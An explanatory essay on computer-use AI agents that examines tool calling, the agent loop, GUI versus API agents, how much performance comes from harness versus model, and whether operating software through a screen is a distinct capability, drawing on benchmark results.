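# Are computer-use agents more than an API with a prompt? What "agentic" capability means and how to measure it

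## How a language model comes to act on a computer

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates ordinary software through the screen. It receives screenshots and returns mouse and keyboard actions, which a surrounding program carries out. The software can be a browser, a spreadsheet or an old booking system built only for human users.

Programs that click through other programs existed before language models. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He et al., 2024) describes two established uses: software testing and "robotic process automation", the scripting of repetitive office work. Both automate a graphical user interface (GUI), which people operate by pointing and typing on a screen, rather than a command-line interface (CLI), which takes typed commands. The scripts followed fixed rules, so someone had to revise them whenever a layout or task changed. A model that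 can take in a screenshot and a plain-language request doesn't need a script for each task. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced computer use in 2024, and OpenAI released its Operator agent in January 2025. Both companies now offer computer use to programmers through their developer platforms.

### From one call to a loop

A language model receives text, images or both from a program and returns text. It cannot act on anything by itself. If the program sends "schedule me a one-hour meeting", the model can only return advice on scheduling one or a false claim to have done it.

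The tool call is the smallest addition that changes this. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, the programmer sends the prompt along with a list of functions, each with a name, a description and a specification of its arguments. The guide's example, `get_weather`, takes a location. When asked about the weather in Paris, the model can return a structured request that names `get_weather` and gives "Paris" as the location, instead of returning prose. That request is still only output, and nobody has looked up the weather yet. The list of functions also reaches the model as text. OpenAI inserts the definitions into the system message, in a syntax it trained the model on, and bills them as input.

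The harness, the ordinary code around the model, runs `get_weather` and gets a temperature of 25 degrees. It then makes a second request that contains the function definitions, the original question, the model's tool call and the result. The model can now use the measured temperature in its answer about Paris. The harness also has controls that the model lacks. Under OpenAI's scheme, the programmer can require a call, force one particular function, limit the choice to a subset or switch tool calls off.

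The second response can also be another tool call, whose result goes into a third request, and so on. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the corresponding page for Claude, calls this repetition of tool requests and returned results without user input the "agent loop". The model's weights stay the same from one step to the next, but its input changes because each request includes the calls and results so far. The harness ends the loop, usually when a response contains an answer and no further calls, or when the run hits a limit (20 responses in one of OpenAI's code samples). The model's output determines the next step in an agent loop, whereas in a workflow the programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance.

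### Two things called an API

People arguing about computer use confuse two meanings of "API" (application programming interface). A model API is a service that lets a program send a prompt to a language model and get its output. An application API is a set of functions that an application, such as a calendar, provides so that other programs can operate it.

A computer-use agent built on a commercial model depends on the model API at every step. It may never use an application API, and people often build one because the application has no API or has one that lacks the needed function. One engineer can therefore correctly call such an agent "an API with a prompt" while another correctly says it works "without an API", because the first means the model API and the second means the application API. In *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), "API" refers to the application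 API. The paper's API agent chooses from predefined functions, fills in the arguments, and can do only what those functions allow.

### Computer use as a tool

A programmer gives a model the ability to click in the same way as `get_weather`, by adding a tool to its list. In OpenAI's current developer guide to computer use, that tool is a single entry called `computer`. The guide's sample task is to make sure that a Filters panel is open and then type "penguin" in a search box. At one point the model returns a call with two actions, a left click at coordinates (405, 157) and then typing "penguin". There are nine such actions, including dragging, scrolling, waiting and requesting a screenshot. The call's status is "completed", which means that the model has finished writing the call, but the actions have not yet been carried out on the screen.

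The harness then carries out the actions as browser or operating-system input, captures the screen and sends the image back with the call's identifier. The cycle repeats until a response contains no more computer calls. An earlier edition of the guide, OpenAI's *Computer use*, noted that the first call often only requests a screenshot, because the model has not yet seen the screen.

Anthropic divides the work in the same way. One entry in the tool list gives Claude 17 tools, such as `left_click`, `type` and `zoom`, but according to the documentation, Claude does not connect to the desktop directly. In Anthropic's sample set-up, the desktop is a small Linux system with Firefox and LibreOffice, shown on a virtual display inside a container. Claude can return several actions at once, typically a click, some typing and a screenshot. If the click fails, the harness must skip the rest and report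 each skipped action as not executed, because the text would otherwise go into whichever field had focus.

That rule points to a difference between `left_click` and `get_weather`, though both are in the same list. The programmer who wrote `get_weather` also wrote down what it does. The effect of a click at (405, 157) depends on what the software has placed there at that moment, and the model has to work out what that is from the image.

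### One meeting, two ways

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the contrast with the task of scheduling a one-hour meeting on Google Calendar for "LLM Agent" at 4:00 PM on March 8.

For the API agent, a developer has already connected a function that creates calendar events and given the harness credentials to use it. The model has to recognise that this function fits the request and fill in its arguments. This takes a little inference, because the request gives a duration and the function may require an end time, in this case 5:00 PM. The harness sends the call to the calendar service, which creates the event and returns a confirmation as text.

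The GUI agent starts from a browser. It might open the calendar's page, move to March, click on the 8th, open the form for a new event, type the title, set the start to 4:00 and the end to 5:00, click "Save", and check a final screenshot to confirm that the event is there. The right action at each step depends on the result of the previous one. For example, the calendar may open on the wrong month, the form may default to half an hour, or a notification may cover the button.

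Both runs create the same calendar entry, and the same model could carry out either. The single call is usually quicker, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to be more reliable too, but Google first had to publish the function and a developer had to connect it. The GUI agent needs a page it can see and a logged-in browser, so somebody must grant it access too.

The contrast between calling functions and operating a graphical interface describes what the model works with directly, but it may not hold for the software underneath. Some vendors wrap a series of clicks in a function. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accounting program that hides its dialog boxes behind `GenerateReport(startDate, endDate)`. An agent makes one function call, and the graphical workflow runs underneath. Graphical actions also depend on code. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) points out that code renders every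 screen an agent observes, and that every click calls other code, such as an event that the browser handles.

### The loop as an equation

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, write the loop down for an agent that works through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The first half of their equation is the agent's choice of an action:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q, h_t)$$

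The second half is the effect of that action on the software, given here without the subscript that tells their four test applications apart:

$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = S(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $q$ is the task and $t$ is the step number. The state $s_t$ is the complete condition of the software at step $t$, including what the screen does not show, and the observation $o_t$ is the part the agent receives. The history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t)$ contains all observations and actions so far. The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible action given the task and the history, and $\sim$ means that the agent draws its action $a_t$ from those probabilities. The software $S$ then produces a new state and observation from the current state and the action.

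In the calendar example, both agents receive the same $q$, the request for a meeting. For the GUI agent, $o_0$ is a screenshot and $a_0$ might be a click on the arrow that leads to the next month. For the API agent, $a_0$ is the call that creates the event, $s_1$ is a calendar with the meeting in it, and $o_1$ is the confirmation. The equation is the same for both agents, and only the sets of possible actions $a_t$ and observations $o_t$ differ.

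The sets of possible actions and observations differ a good deal between agents that use a screen and agents that use a command line. On a screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels, a single left click can land in 1,296,000 places. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies nearly the same formula to command-line agents, compares the observations. A screenshot is an array of height times width times three colour values, or close to 3.9 million numbers for that screen. A command's output is a string of characters, with an exit code that directly indicates success or failure. The paper treats the text as cleaner evidence of what happened, but considers typed commands more consequential and harder to undo than clicks.

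The shared formula also fits a thermostat, with the temperature as the observation and the heater switch as the action. It describes how an agent and its surroundings take turns, but not how hard it is to find a good $\pi$ for a given pair of action and observation sets, or whether a $\pi$ that is good for one pair is useful for another.

$\pi$ depends on the harness as well as the model, because the harness determines how much of $h_t$ the model sees. Aggarwal and Welleck keep the text of the interaction but remove the ten oldest screenshots whenever the count reaches twenty, and they allow up to 16 mouse or keyboard inputs before the model sees the screen again. With other settings, the same model could behave differently on the same task. Developers also have to keep track of the state of the machine. OpenAI warns them that it is separate from the conversation with the model, so resuming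 the conversation does not restore a closed browser session or a login.

### Coding agents, and what "computer use" covers

A coding agent, which acts mainly by writing and running code or shell commands, differs from both agents in the calendar example. Like the API agent, it issues a tool call and gets text back. But its tool may be a single function that runs any program the agent writes, so nobody has to prepare a function for each task. To schedule the meeting, it could write a script that calls Google's calendar service or one that drives the browser.

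OpenAI now recommends something close to that second option. It advises developers using GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to prefer code execution to the `computer` tool. In the sample code, the model gets one function, which runs Python on a desktop with PyAutoGUI, a library that moves the mouse, presses keys and takes screenshots. One call can then contain a loop or a condition as well as clicks. The agent still looks at a screen and operates its controls, but it does so by writing programs, so it would be arbitrary to put it under only one of the two headings.

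Some researchers also extend computer use beyond the graphical interface. *CLI-Anything* (2026) argues that agents handle structured commands and machine-readable output better than pixels, so it converts existing applications into command-line versions and calls the result computer use. *HybridCUA* (2026) has agents combine the two interfaces, because moving files or repeating an edit can take a long series of clicks when a short program would do.

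The term "computer use" has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, it means operating a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Aggarwal and Welleck define it this way, as does OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a page on the coding agent Codex. There, computer use is an extra feature that lets Codex operate graphical programs on a Mac when command-line tools and ready-made integrations are not enough.

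In its broad sense, the term "computer-use agent" also covers agents that use a shell. *TClone* (2026) includes terminals and file systems among such an agent's interfaces, includes shell commands and code edits among its actions, and lists Codex as an example. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* treats GUI agents and CLI agents as two kinds of computer-use agent. Product documentation can be just as broad. AWS's *Configure an Amazon Bedrock Agent to complete tasks with computer use tools* includes a text editor and a Bash shell along with the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's usage falls somewhere between the broad and narrow senses. Its computer toolset contains only screen, mouse and keyboard functions, but its introductory example adds a shell and a text editor, which Claude typically uses alongside that toolset.

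The definition of "computer use" affects what a test measures. If the task is to rename two hundred files, an agent with shell access can do it with one command and earn a point for "computer use" without clicking anything. Comparisons between interfaces therefore need to use the narrow sense of the term and state separately which systems have shell access.

Does a model that operates software through its screen use a different kind of capability from one that calls predefined functions, or the same capability through a different interface? If the interface does not determine whether a system is agentic, what should evaluators measure?

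## The case that a computer-use agent is an API with a prompt

The deflationary view is that a computer-use agent is familiar technology with a grand name. Matt Bruenig, a lawyer and policy analyst, argued for it in a February 2026 post, *What even is an autonomous AI agent?*. The post introduces a video in which he writes his own harness, "Bruenig Code", because he finds most talk about agents confusing and mystical-sounding. He says language models are just like other APIs: "you send text to them, they send text back." In his account, the models don't control anyone's computer, run a browser or do the shopping, but people can accomplish a lot by cleverly building other tools around this exchange of text.

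Several engineers have made the same point by building an agent in public. In *You Should Write An Agent*, on the hosting company Fly.io's site, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek starts with 15 lines of Python that resend the whole conversation at every turn to the model, which he calls a "stateless black box". He then adds one tool, `ping`, which checks whether a machine on the internet responds. *Let's build a tool-using agent*, on the engineer Eric Rescorla's site Educated Guesswork, builds a toy thermostat and stresses that the wrapper code performs every tool action. The AI educator Jeremy Howard teaches that an agent is "just an LLM in a while loop", according to the course notes *Creating Your Own LLM Agent*. The programmer Simon Willison says that a model, a system prompt and tools in a loop are most of what a coding agent needs.

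Ariya Hidayat makes a similar but narrower complaint in *Not Everything is an Agent* (2025). He objects to organisations calling ordinary programs agents, even when the program only sends a single web request to a hosted model. He exempts coding and computer use, where he thinks models do begin to resemble the autonomous agents people were promised.

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. Applied to computer use, it might run like this:

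1. At each step, the harness makes one call to a model API. It sends text and images, and text comes back.
2. The screen tool is one more function with arguments. `click(x, y)` has the same form as `get_weather(location)`.
3. The harness that carries out the click is ordinary code.
4. Model calls, functions and ordinary code are all familiar, and combining them adds nothing new in kind.
5. So a computer-use agent is nothing new in kind. It is an API with a prompt.

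Published harnesses fit the description in premises 1 to 3. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, documents a harness that runs the same loop as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark that uses Salesforce's business software, lists its agents' actions as functions, such as `click(x, y, clicks, button)`. Resizing the screenshot adds only a simple step. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast such agents work, notes that the harness must then convert the model's coordinates back to desktop pixels before it clicks.

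Unlike the earlier premises, premise 4 can't be checked by reading code, because whether the combination is "new in kind" depends on the purpose of the classification.

### Three claims in one slogan

Someone who says "it's just an API with a prompt" may be making a claim about composition, about explanation or about prediction.

The composition claim is that the system consists of a model API, some functions and a loop. One can check this by reading the harness and logging what passes between the harness and the model.

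The explanation claim is that the agent's competence comes from the harness and tools rather than the model. Testing this requires experiments that swap the harness while keeping the model fixed, and vice versa, because source code can't settle it.

According to the prediction claim, a model's scores on single calls are enough to predict how well the agent will do. Testing this claim requires scoring the same models on single calls and on whole tasks, then checking whether the first scores predict the second.

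Bruenig clearly makes the composition claim, and his remark about clever tools suggests he leans towards the explanation claim. He doesn't discuss prediction, but an evaluator who takes the slogan literally and therefore tests only the model is relying on the prediction claim.

### What a stateless function can do in a loop

The harnesses above establish that the composition claim is true. The model keeps nothing between calls, but that doesn't imply that it can't respond to its own mistakes.

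Suppose the GUI agent in the calendar example has filled in the meeting form and returns a click on "Save". A notification has just appeared over the button, so the click lands on the notification and the form stays open. The harness reports no error, because it delivered a click at those coordinates. Its next request includes the click and a new screenshot, which shows the open form with the notification covering "Save". The model returns a click that closes the notification and then a second click on "Save". The next screenshot shows the meeting in the calendar.

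If the harness had resent the earlier request, the model would probably have returned the same useless click. It returned something else because its first output had changed its next input. The memory this required was in the transcript and on the calendar page. The model, harness and page together form a controller, a system that acts, observes the result and acts again to get closer to a goal. A thermostat is also a controller, and its switch has no memory.

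*EnvOS* (2026) uses a browser harness that simplifies this further. The model starts afresh at every step, with the current page and a short memo it wrote earlier. All the memory is stored outside the model, but the model wrote it, so it would be odd to credit either the model or the harness alone with remembering.

A small calculation shows how much the loop can matter. Suppose a task takes $n$ steps and each action works with probability $p$. When an action fails, the agent notices with probability $d$ and tries again, with the same chance of success. A failure that it misses ruins the task. If the steps are independent and a failed attempt does no damage, the probability $P$ of finishing the task is

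$$P = \left(\frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,d}\right)^n$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $n = 20$, an agent that never notices its failures finishes about 36% of the time. If it notices half of them, it finishes 59% of the time, and if it notices four in five, 81%. All three agents would get the same score on a test of their next click. Real failures are less simple, since a click on "Delete" may not allow a second try.

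### Where the competence comes from

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the calendar example, defend the explanation claim in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that error recovery is a property of the harness, because the model sees only the context that the harness constructs, retains nothing else between steps and gets feedback only through the harness. They conclude that the harness is the controller. They grant that a better model makes fewer errors, but hold that upgrading the model doesn't improve the response to an error once it has occurred.

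I think the failed click counts against that last step. <br>

The repair depended on the second screenshot, which the harness supplied. But no code in the harness detected that the form was still open or that a notification was in the way. With the same harness, a model that misread the screenshot would have carried on as if the meeting had been saved.

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested something close to that skill. In one task, models saw the screen before and after a single action and had to infer the action. In the other, they put three shuffled screenshots from a desktop session in order. The best model ordered 65.1% of the ordinary triples correctly, compared with about 17% for random guessing. On F1, a score out of 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, models reached 0.96 for recognising clicks but only 0.76 for drags. The models were tested without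 a harness, so how well an agent can tell what its last action did depends at least partly on the model.

The experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues supports their position better than the control theory does. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, twice in each of three harnesses. The minimal harness had no retries, checks or compression of the history. The fullest had all of these and could also detect repeated actions and roll back to an earlier state. GLM-5.1 scored 52.5% in the minimal harness and 65.5% in the fullest, and the other two models each gained 8.5 points. Changing the model within a harness changed the score by at most 5 points.

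They also report that two models swapped rank between harnesses in six of nine comparisons. Three of those swaps depend on a gap of half a point, or one attempt out of 200. The design also favours the harness, since the researchers picked models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and built harnesses to differ. They acknowledge this, limit their thesis to long tasks and models of comparable strength, and don't claim that the ratio is universal.

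*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. It tested three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, on 642 coding tasks in three public harnesses, one of which offers only a shell. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored about the same in all three, while Inkling's score varied by 7.5 points. The choice of model accounted for 2.7% of the variance in whether a run solved its task, the choice of harness for 0.3%, and the task itself for 32%. Most of the rest was variation between runs. The harness had more effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. However, most scores were above 90%, so a better harness could not have raised them much.

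Two other sources compare published scores. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) tracks the scores of one harness, roughly 100 lines of Python, as its model changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses the public SWE-bench leaderboard, where teams submitted different pairs of model and harness.

| Source | Change in score when only the harness changes (points) | Change in score when only the model changes (points) |
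|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 8.5 to 13.0 | 2.5 to 5.0 |
| Dan and colleagues | 0.9 to 7.5 | 6.1 to 12.5 |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | 0.8 (Opus 4.5, minimal or rich harness) | 24.0 (3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5) |
| *Coding Agents Have Converged* | 15.6 (median range) | 12.0 (median range) |

These results are compatible because each compares the spread among particular harnesses with the spread among particular models, and a researcher can make either spread larger by choosing a wider range. The harness makes most of the difference when the comparison uses three nearly equal models, but the model does when it uses three competent harnesses. In a broader analysis of agent leaderboards, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine benchmarks and found about even odds that models vary more than harnesses.

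Stronger models do not necessarily depend less on the harness. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, expects future agents to need less guiding code (*build an autonomous agent using this simple recipe*). In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested a related, preregistered prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. He ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions, and the prediction failed. Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest difference between harnesses, 28 points on the harder questions, while GPT-5.5 varied by only 4 to 6. The 28-point gap needs some caution because it excludes runs hit by a software defect (counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points) and because the baseline harness had different tools from the other two.

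Almost all of this evidence comes from coding and question answering, so applying it to agents that work through a screen takes some extrapolation. The nearest case in the analysis by Hardy and colleagues is Online-Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark. They estimated how well two harnesses would agree on the ranking of models, where 1 is full agreement, and got 0.151, the lowest of the nine benchmarks. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) notes that scoring a model on the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified requires choosing a harness, and the one it chose adds a shell and a file editor. *MyPCBench* gave six models the same screen and shell tools, and one small Qwen model scored zero after producing malformed tool calls that mixed two formats. That failure could be attributed to the model or to the harness, which offered it both formats.

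Rescorla's thermostat is a small example of the same entanglement. When he asked a small model to turn on the heat without mentioning that it had a tool for this, it read the temperature and then responded that it couldn't control physical devices. When he mentioned the tool, the model called it, but if the tool returned an empty result, the model again responded that it had no access. He fixed this by making the tool return "The heat is now on". That sentence in the harness made up for a weakness in the model, though he expects a smarter model would have done better without it.

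So the explanation claim is false as a general statement, although it is right that a harness can add a lot. Ptacek's essay is as deflationary as any, but he also credits the model. When he asked his agent to describe the connection to Google, it pinged three different addresses, and he points out that he never wrote a loop to do that. He also tells readers that they could write their own version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but not of the model inside it.

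### Whether single calls predict the agent

A common single-call test shows a model one screen from a recorded session and checks whether its next action matches the recorded one. Such tests are informative. *UItron* (2025), which presents a model trained to operate graphical interfaces, reports that success rates on single steps and on whole recorded tasks rise together.

Tests on recorded tasks can still give a badly wrong success rate. *UItron* also found that the same model consistently scored higher in live tasks than in recorded ones. The paper suggests that a live agent can explore and recover, whereas one wrong step in a recorded task fails the whole task. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent whose success rate rose from 12% to 36% when its developers evaluated it live instead.

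Part of that gap arises because a recording contains only one route to the goal, and the agent may take another. *BacktrackAgent* (2025) includes a worked example with three tasks and ten steps. By one measure, seven of the ten steps match the reference and only one task matches it all the way through, yet all three tasks succeed. A single-call test that accepted several correct answers could remove this part of the gap, but not the part due to recovery, because recovery takes at least two calls. The rise from 12% to 36% isn't enough to tell how large each part is.

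A deflationist could respond by testing more skills. They could measure how often the model picks a good action, separately measure how often it notices a bad one, as Pillai and colleagues come close to doing, and put both numbers into a formula like the one above. This approach is sensible, but it hasn't yet produced forecasts that anyone can check. Pillai and colleagues tested models with leading results on computer-use benchmarks, and the best score at ordering screenshots was 65.1%. It would have been hard to guess from that score that the best agents at the time were completing more than 85% of OSWorld-Verified.

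The test is also difficult to write. By the fifteenth step, an agent sees a screen that its first fourteen actions produced, including any mistakes. Recordings of competent people contain few such screens, so the evaluator has to collect them by running the agent in its harness, and a different harness will lead it to different screens. A set of single calls that covered all these situations might well predict the agent's performance, but only because the evaluator had already run the loop to build it.

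### The deflationist's best reply

A deflationist can give up the strong forms of the explanation and prediction claims and still reasonably reply that the feedback loop is neither new nor specific to computer use. Engineers were building controllers out of memoryless parts long before language models. An agent can also recover from an error like the failed click without using a screen. If the calendar service rejects an API agent's request because the end time is missing, the error message goes into the next request and the model can add the time. The loop therefore distinguishes an agent from a single call, but not a computer-use agent from an API agent.

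Those who claim a new kind of capability then have the burden of naming a measurement that the simpler description gets wrong. That description is a model that can call functions and read images, in a loop that returns the results. If two models did equally well with prepared functions and at reading screenshots, and ran in the same harness, but one was far better at operating software that neither had met before, the simpler description would be missing something. Hidayat's advice to ask for successful evaluations and discount anecdotes about a few good calls also applies here.

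The reply works only if the simpler description could be wrong. "An API with a prompt" fits the thermostat that denied having a heater as well as it fits an agent that completes most OSWorld-Verified tasks. The description doesn't predict any measurement, so no measurement could contradict it. The deflationist can put the burden of proof on the other side only by using the longer description, saying which skills it includes and how to score them, and accepting the predictions that follow.

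## The case that general computer use is a different kind of capability

When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, it made roughly the claim that the deflationists deny. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) calls the work "something fundamentally new" because the company was teaching Claude general computer skills instead of building a separate tool for each task. According to Anthropic's companion post, *Developing a computer use model*, developers had until then "made tools fit the model" by building custom environments, and now they could "make the model fit the tools".

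The companion post reports that Anthropic trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. The skill carried over to other software faster than the researchers expected, and Claude retried when it hit an obstacle. The skill was still weak, with Claude scoring 14.9% on OSWorld, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model of the same type and 70–75% for people.

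Both posts also partly support the deflationist view. The announcement says that Anthropic "built an API" to let Claude perceive and operate computer interfaces. The companion post says that computer use mainly makes it easier for models to apply skills they already have, "rather than fundamentally increasing those skills", and gives this as a reason the company was more worried about present-day harms than future ones.

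Yu Su, who studies computer-use agents at Ohio State University, argues in *Computer Use: Modern Moravec's Paradox* (2025) that clicking and typing are only the visible part of computer use, which also requires planning, perception, memory, keeping track of the software's state and predicting what an action will do. The title refers to the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is easier to make computers do well on adult reasoning tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Su saw the same pattern in 2025, when models were reaching gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems while computer-use agents completed about 30–60% of benchmark tasks that were mostly simple.

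The difficulty Su started from has since shrunk, as the best agents' scores on OSWorld-Verified show. This doesn't refute his account of what computer use involves, but low scores can no longer serve as evidence for it. Such scores were never strong evidence of a separate kind of capability, because one task can be much harder than another and still need the same kind, as with multiplying twenty-digit numbers rather than two-digit ones.

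Su contrasts formal systems such as mathematics and code, whose rules are regular, with everyday software, where each application has its own rules. He doesn't draw the line between screens and APIs. His definition of a computer-use agent, which is broader than the one used here, explicitly includes agents that work through APIs, command lines and file systems.

Without a test for "different in kind," the disagreement is only about words. One workable test is to imagine developers adding more and more prepared functions to an API agent. The difference is one of kind if part of the gap with a computer-use agent would remain however many functions they added, and one of degree otherwise. Four arguments for a special capability give different results on this test.

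### Coverage: software without an adequate API

The most practical argument is that much software has no usable API. Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) say in *Surfer 2* that agents often encounter tools with neither an API nor a ready-made connector, which leaves the graphical interface as "the only viable control surface". They work at H Company, which develops such agents. Their agent works from screenshots alone on websites, desktop programs and Android phones, whereas earlier systems needed a separate specialised interface for each. It completed 60.1% of OSWorld tasks under rules that allowed only actions a person could perform with a mouse and keyboard.

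The argument also applies to software that has an API. A professional code editor contains a debugger, a search function, version control and hundreds of extensions. A developer would have to wrap each feature in a function before an API agent could use them all, and then repeat the work for the next editor. An agent that can operate the editor's window can use the same features without any wrappers.

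This is a difference of degree, since every function a developer adds leaves one fewer thing that only the screen can do. The difference is also more in what the agent can reach than in how skilled it is. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, separate "action coverage", which grows when a harness exposes more applications, from "policy competence", which grows when the model chooses better actions through the same interface. Giving a model a mouse increases its coverage at once and may do nothing for its competence. Zhu and Cai therefore see a tradeoff between API calls, which have precise meanings, and screens, which reach more software. They reject the idea that APIs make for limited agents and screens for general ones.

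An inventory showing that prepared functions already cover nearly everything people do in common software would count against the coverage argument.

### Open action space: operations that nobody listed

OpenAI's `computer` tool has only nine actions, but an agent can combine clicks and keystrokes into operations that nobody specified in advance. These combinations matter because of the states they can lead to. The ability to combine actions doesn't by itself set computer use apart, since an agent with 83 prepared functions can make $83^{10}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{19}$, different sequences of ten calls, even without varying the arguments. Let $A$ be the set of actions available to an agent, and let $R(A)$ be the set of states the software can end up in after some finite sequence of those actions.

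*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) reports tests of agents on ERPNext, a program for running a business's accounts and stock. The agents used a connector built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering functions to models. The connector had functions for creating, reading and updating records but none for deleting them. No sequence of creations and updates removes a record, so a database without that record lies outside $R(A)$ however long the agent works, whereas an agent with a mouse and the right permissions can click "Delete".

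With a mouse and keyboard, $R(A)$ contains whatever a person with the same login could bring about through the interface, and it grows whenever the vendor adds a menu item. With prepared functions, $R(A)$ grows only when somebody writes a new function or extends an existing one.

This is a difference in kind by the test above. A developer can fix any particular omission, as one extra function would have done for ERPNext, but a list of specific operations never includes the ones its author didn't think of. However, the difference lies in the interface rather than the model, since a model that clicks at random has the same very large $R(A)$ as a skilled one even though it completes no tasks.

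Openness might still not matter much in practice. One could test this by logging what computer-use agents do for a few months, turning the common operations into functions, and measuring how many of the next month's tasks those functions could handle. If they could handle nearly all of them, a fixed list of functions would be enough for what people need.

### Perception: finding the state on a screen made for people

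Su calls the graphical interface "a lossy rendering of a hidden program". A web page has underlying business rules, and each action has conditions and effects, but the screen shows only some of these. A greyed-out "Submit" button shows that something is missing from a form but not what. A well-designed API would return an error naming the missing field.

One of the two skills involved is locating things on the screen. Anthropic's 2024 post says that training Claude to count pixels accurately was critical, because otherwise it struggled to give mouse commands. But developers can give this job to another component. Surfer 2 passes a description such as "blue submit button" to a separate, specialised model, which returns the coordinates. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes a browser tool that gives Claude the page's structure as well as its image, which the company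 says lets agents target elements more reliably than with pixels alone. Since a separate model can do the locating, and text can partly replace it, this skill doesn't look like a separate kind of agency.

Inferring the hidden program is the more interesting skill, but agents also need it when they work without a screen. ServiceNow, a platform for managing a company's IT support, lets an administrator impersonate another user. When Bechard and colleagues gave an agent a terminal and no browser, it found what looked like the right address for this feature, sent a request and got back the standard code for success. The impersonation never took effect because it depended on cookies in a browser session. The response left out as much information as any screen does, and was arguably worse because it was misleading.

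Having to read a screen therefore makes computer use different in degree. A program's state is usually harder to recover from a screen than from structured text, and how much harder depends on the software. The argument from perception would lose most of its remaining force if agents did equally well from pixels and from a text description of the same controls. It would be stronger if models that did equally well with prepared functions consistently performed very differently when they had to read a screen.

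### Learning in use: working out unfamiliar software

Su describes every website and application as an idiosyncratic, changing "micro-world". The same thing is called an issue in GitHub, a ticket in Jira, a card in Trello and a task in Asana. Online shops differ in whether they ask for a login before or after payment, and in whether they check a postal code as the customer types it or when the customer submits the form. People seldom write down other details, such as the usual way to file an expense claim in a particular company's portal. His extreme example is Amazon's cloud console, where hundreds of services combine into thousands of workflows and professionals typically train for months to earn a certificate. He thinks it implausible that one fixed model could contain all of this knowledge, and expects that an agent would have to keep learning on the job.

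With a prepared function, somebody has already done most of this learning. The developer who connected Google Calendar's event function had to find out how it represents time zones, which fields it requires and what happens when two meetings overlap, and then put the useful part into a description and a list of arguments. This is the difference between "making tools fit the model", where a person learns the software in advance, and "making the model fit the tools", where the system learns it during the task.

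Adding functions reduces how much an agent has to learn but never gives it the ability to learn, so the ability to learn is also a difference in kind under the test. This is the best of the four arguments for a distinct capability because, unlike openness, it concerns the system's skill and not just its interface.

Agents that work from a terminal rather than a screen can also benefit from learning how an application behaves. Bechard and colleagues let an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 keep a folder of notes while it worked through hundreds of tasks from a terminal. It wrote 38 files, mostly instructions with warnings. In one, it recorded that the ERPNext setting `so_required=1` does the opposite of what it appears to mean and allows invoices without sales orders. Its success rate was higher than that of an agent that started afresh each time, by 5.3 points on ERPNext, 3.4 on ServiceNow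 and 1.6 on GitLab, a software development platform. The average cost of a ServiceNow task fell from $0.78 to $0.44. On GitLab the agent wrote only two files, presumably because the model already knew that platform's API well. Each sequence ran only once and in one order, so these gains are rough estimates.

It would count against the learning argument if an agent's hundredth task in a new application cost as much and was as likely to fail as its first. It would also count against it if an agent did well in software resembling its training data but badly wherever the conventions were new, even with time to explore. Su himself lists it as an open question whether models trained in sandboxes will generalise to real environments that differ a lot from them. Anthropic's calculator story is encouraging but only an anecdote, and success on unfamiliar software would be much better evidence.

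### The objection from the shell

The two arguments that pass the test share a weakness, because both also apply to agents that don't use a screen. An agent with a shell and a programming language can carry out operations that nobody listed by writing a program for each one. It has to infer hidden state from what its commands return, and it can learn an unfamiliar system by reading documentation and trying things. If these features distinguish general computer use, coding agents have them too, and the important distinction would be between fixed function lists and open-ended interfaces, which include both the shell and the screen.

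The alen.ro blog post *The loop matters more than the interface* describes giving the coding agent Claude Code broad access to a Mac. The agent read workout data, wrote into a notes application, queried web analytics and interacted with iMessage. The post concludes that programs already have some way to query or change almost everything on a computer, and that the interface is data rather than pixels.

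Bechard and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the same four models 729 tasks on ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext in three set-ups. One agent had a fixed list of functions from an MCP connector, another had a browser, and the third had a terminal and a file system from which it could call the platform's API. Depending on the model, the agents with fixed lists completed 33–39% of the tasks, the browser agents 69–80% and the terminal agents 73–79%. For three of the four models, the browser and terminal agents' completion rates were within about a percentage point of each other.

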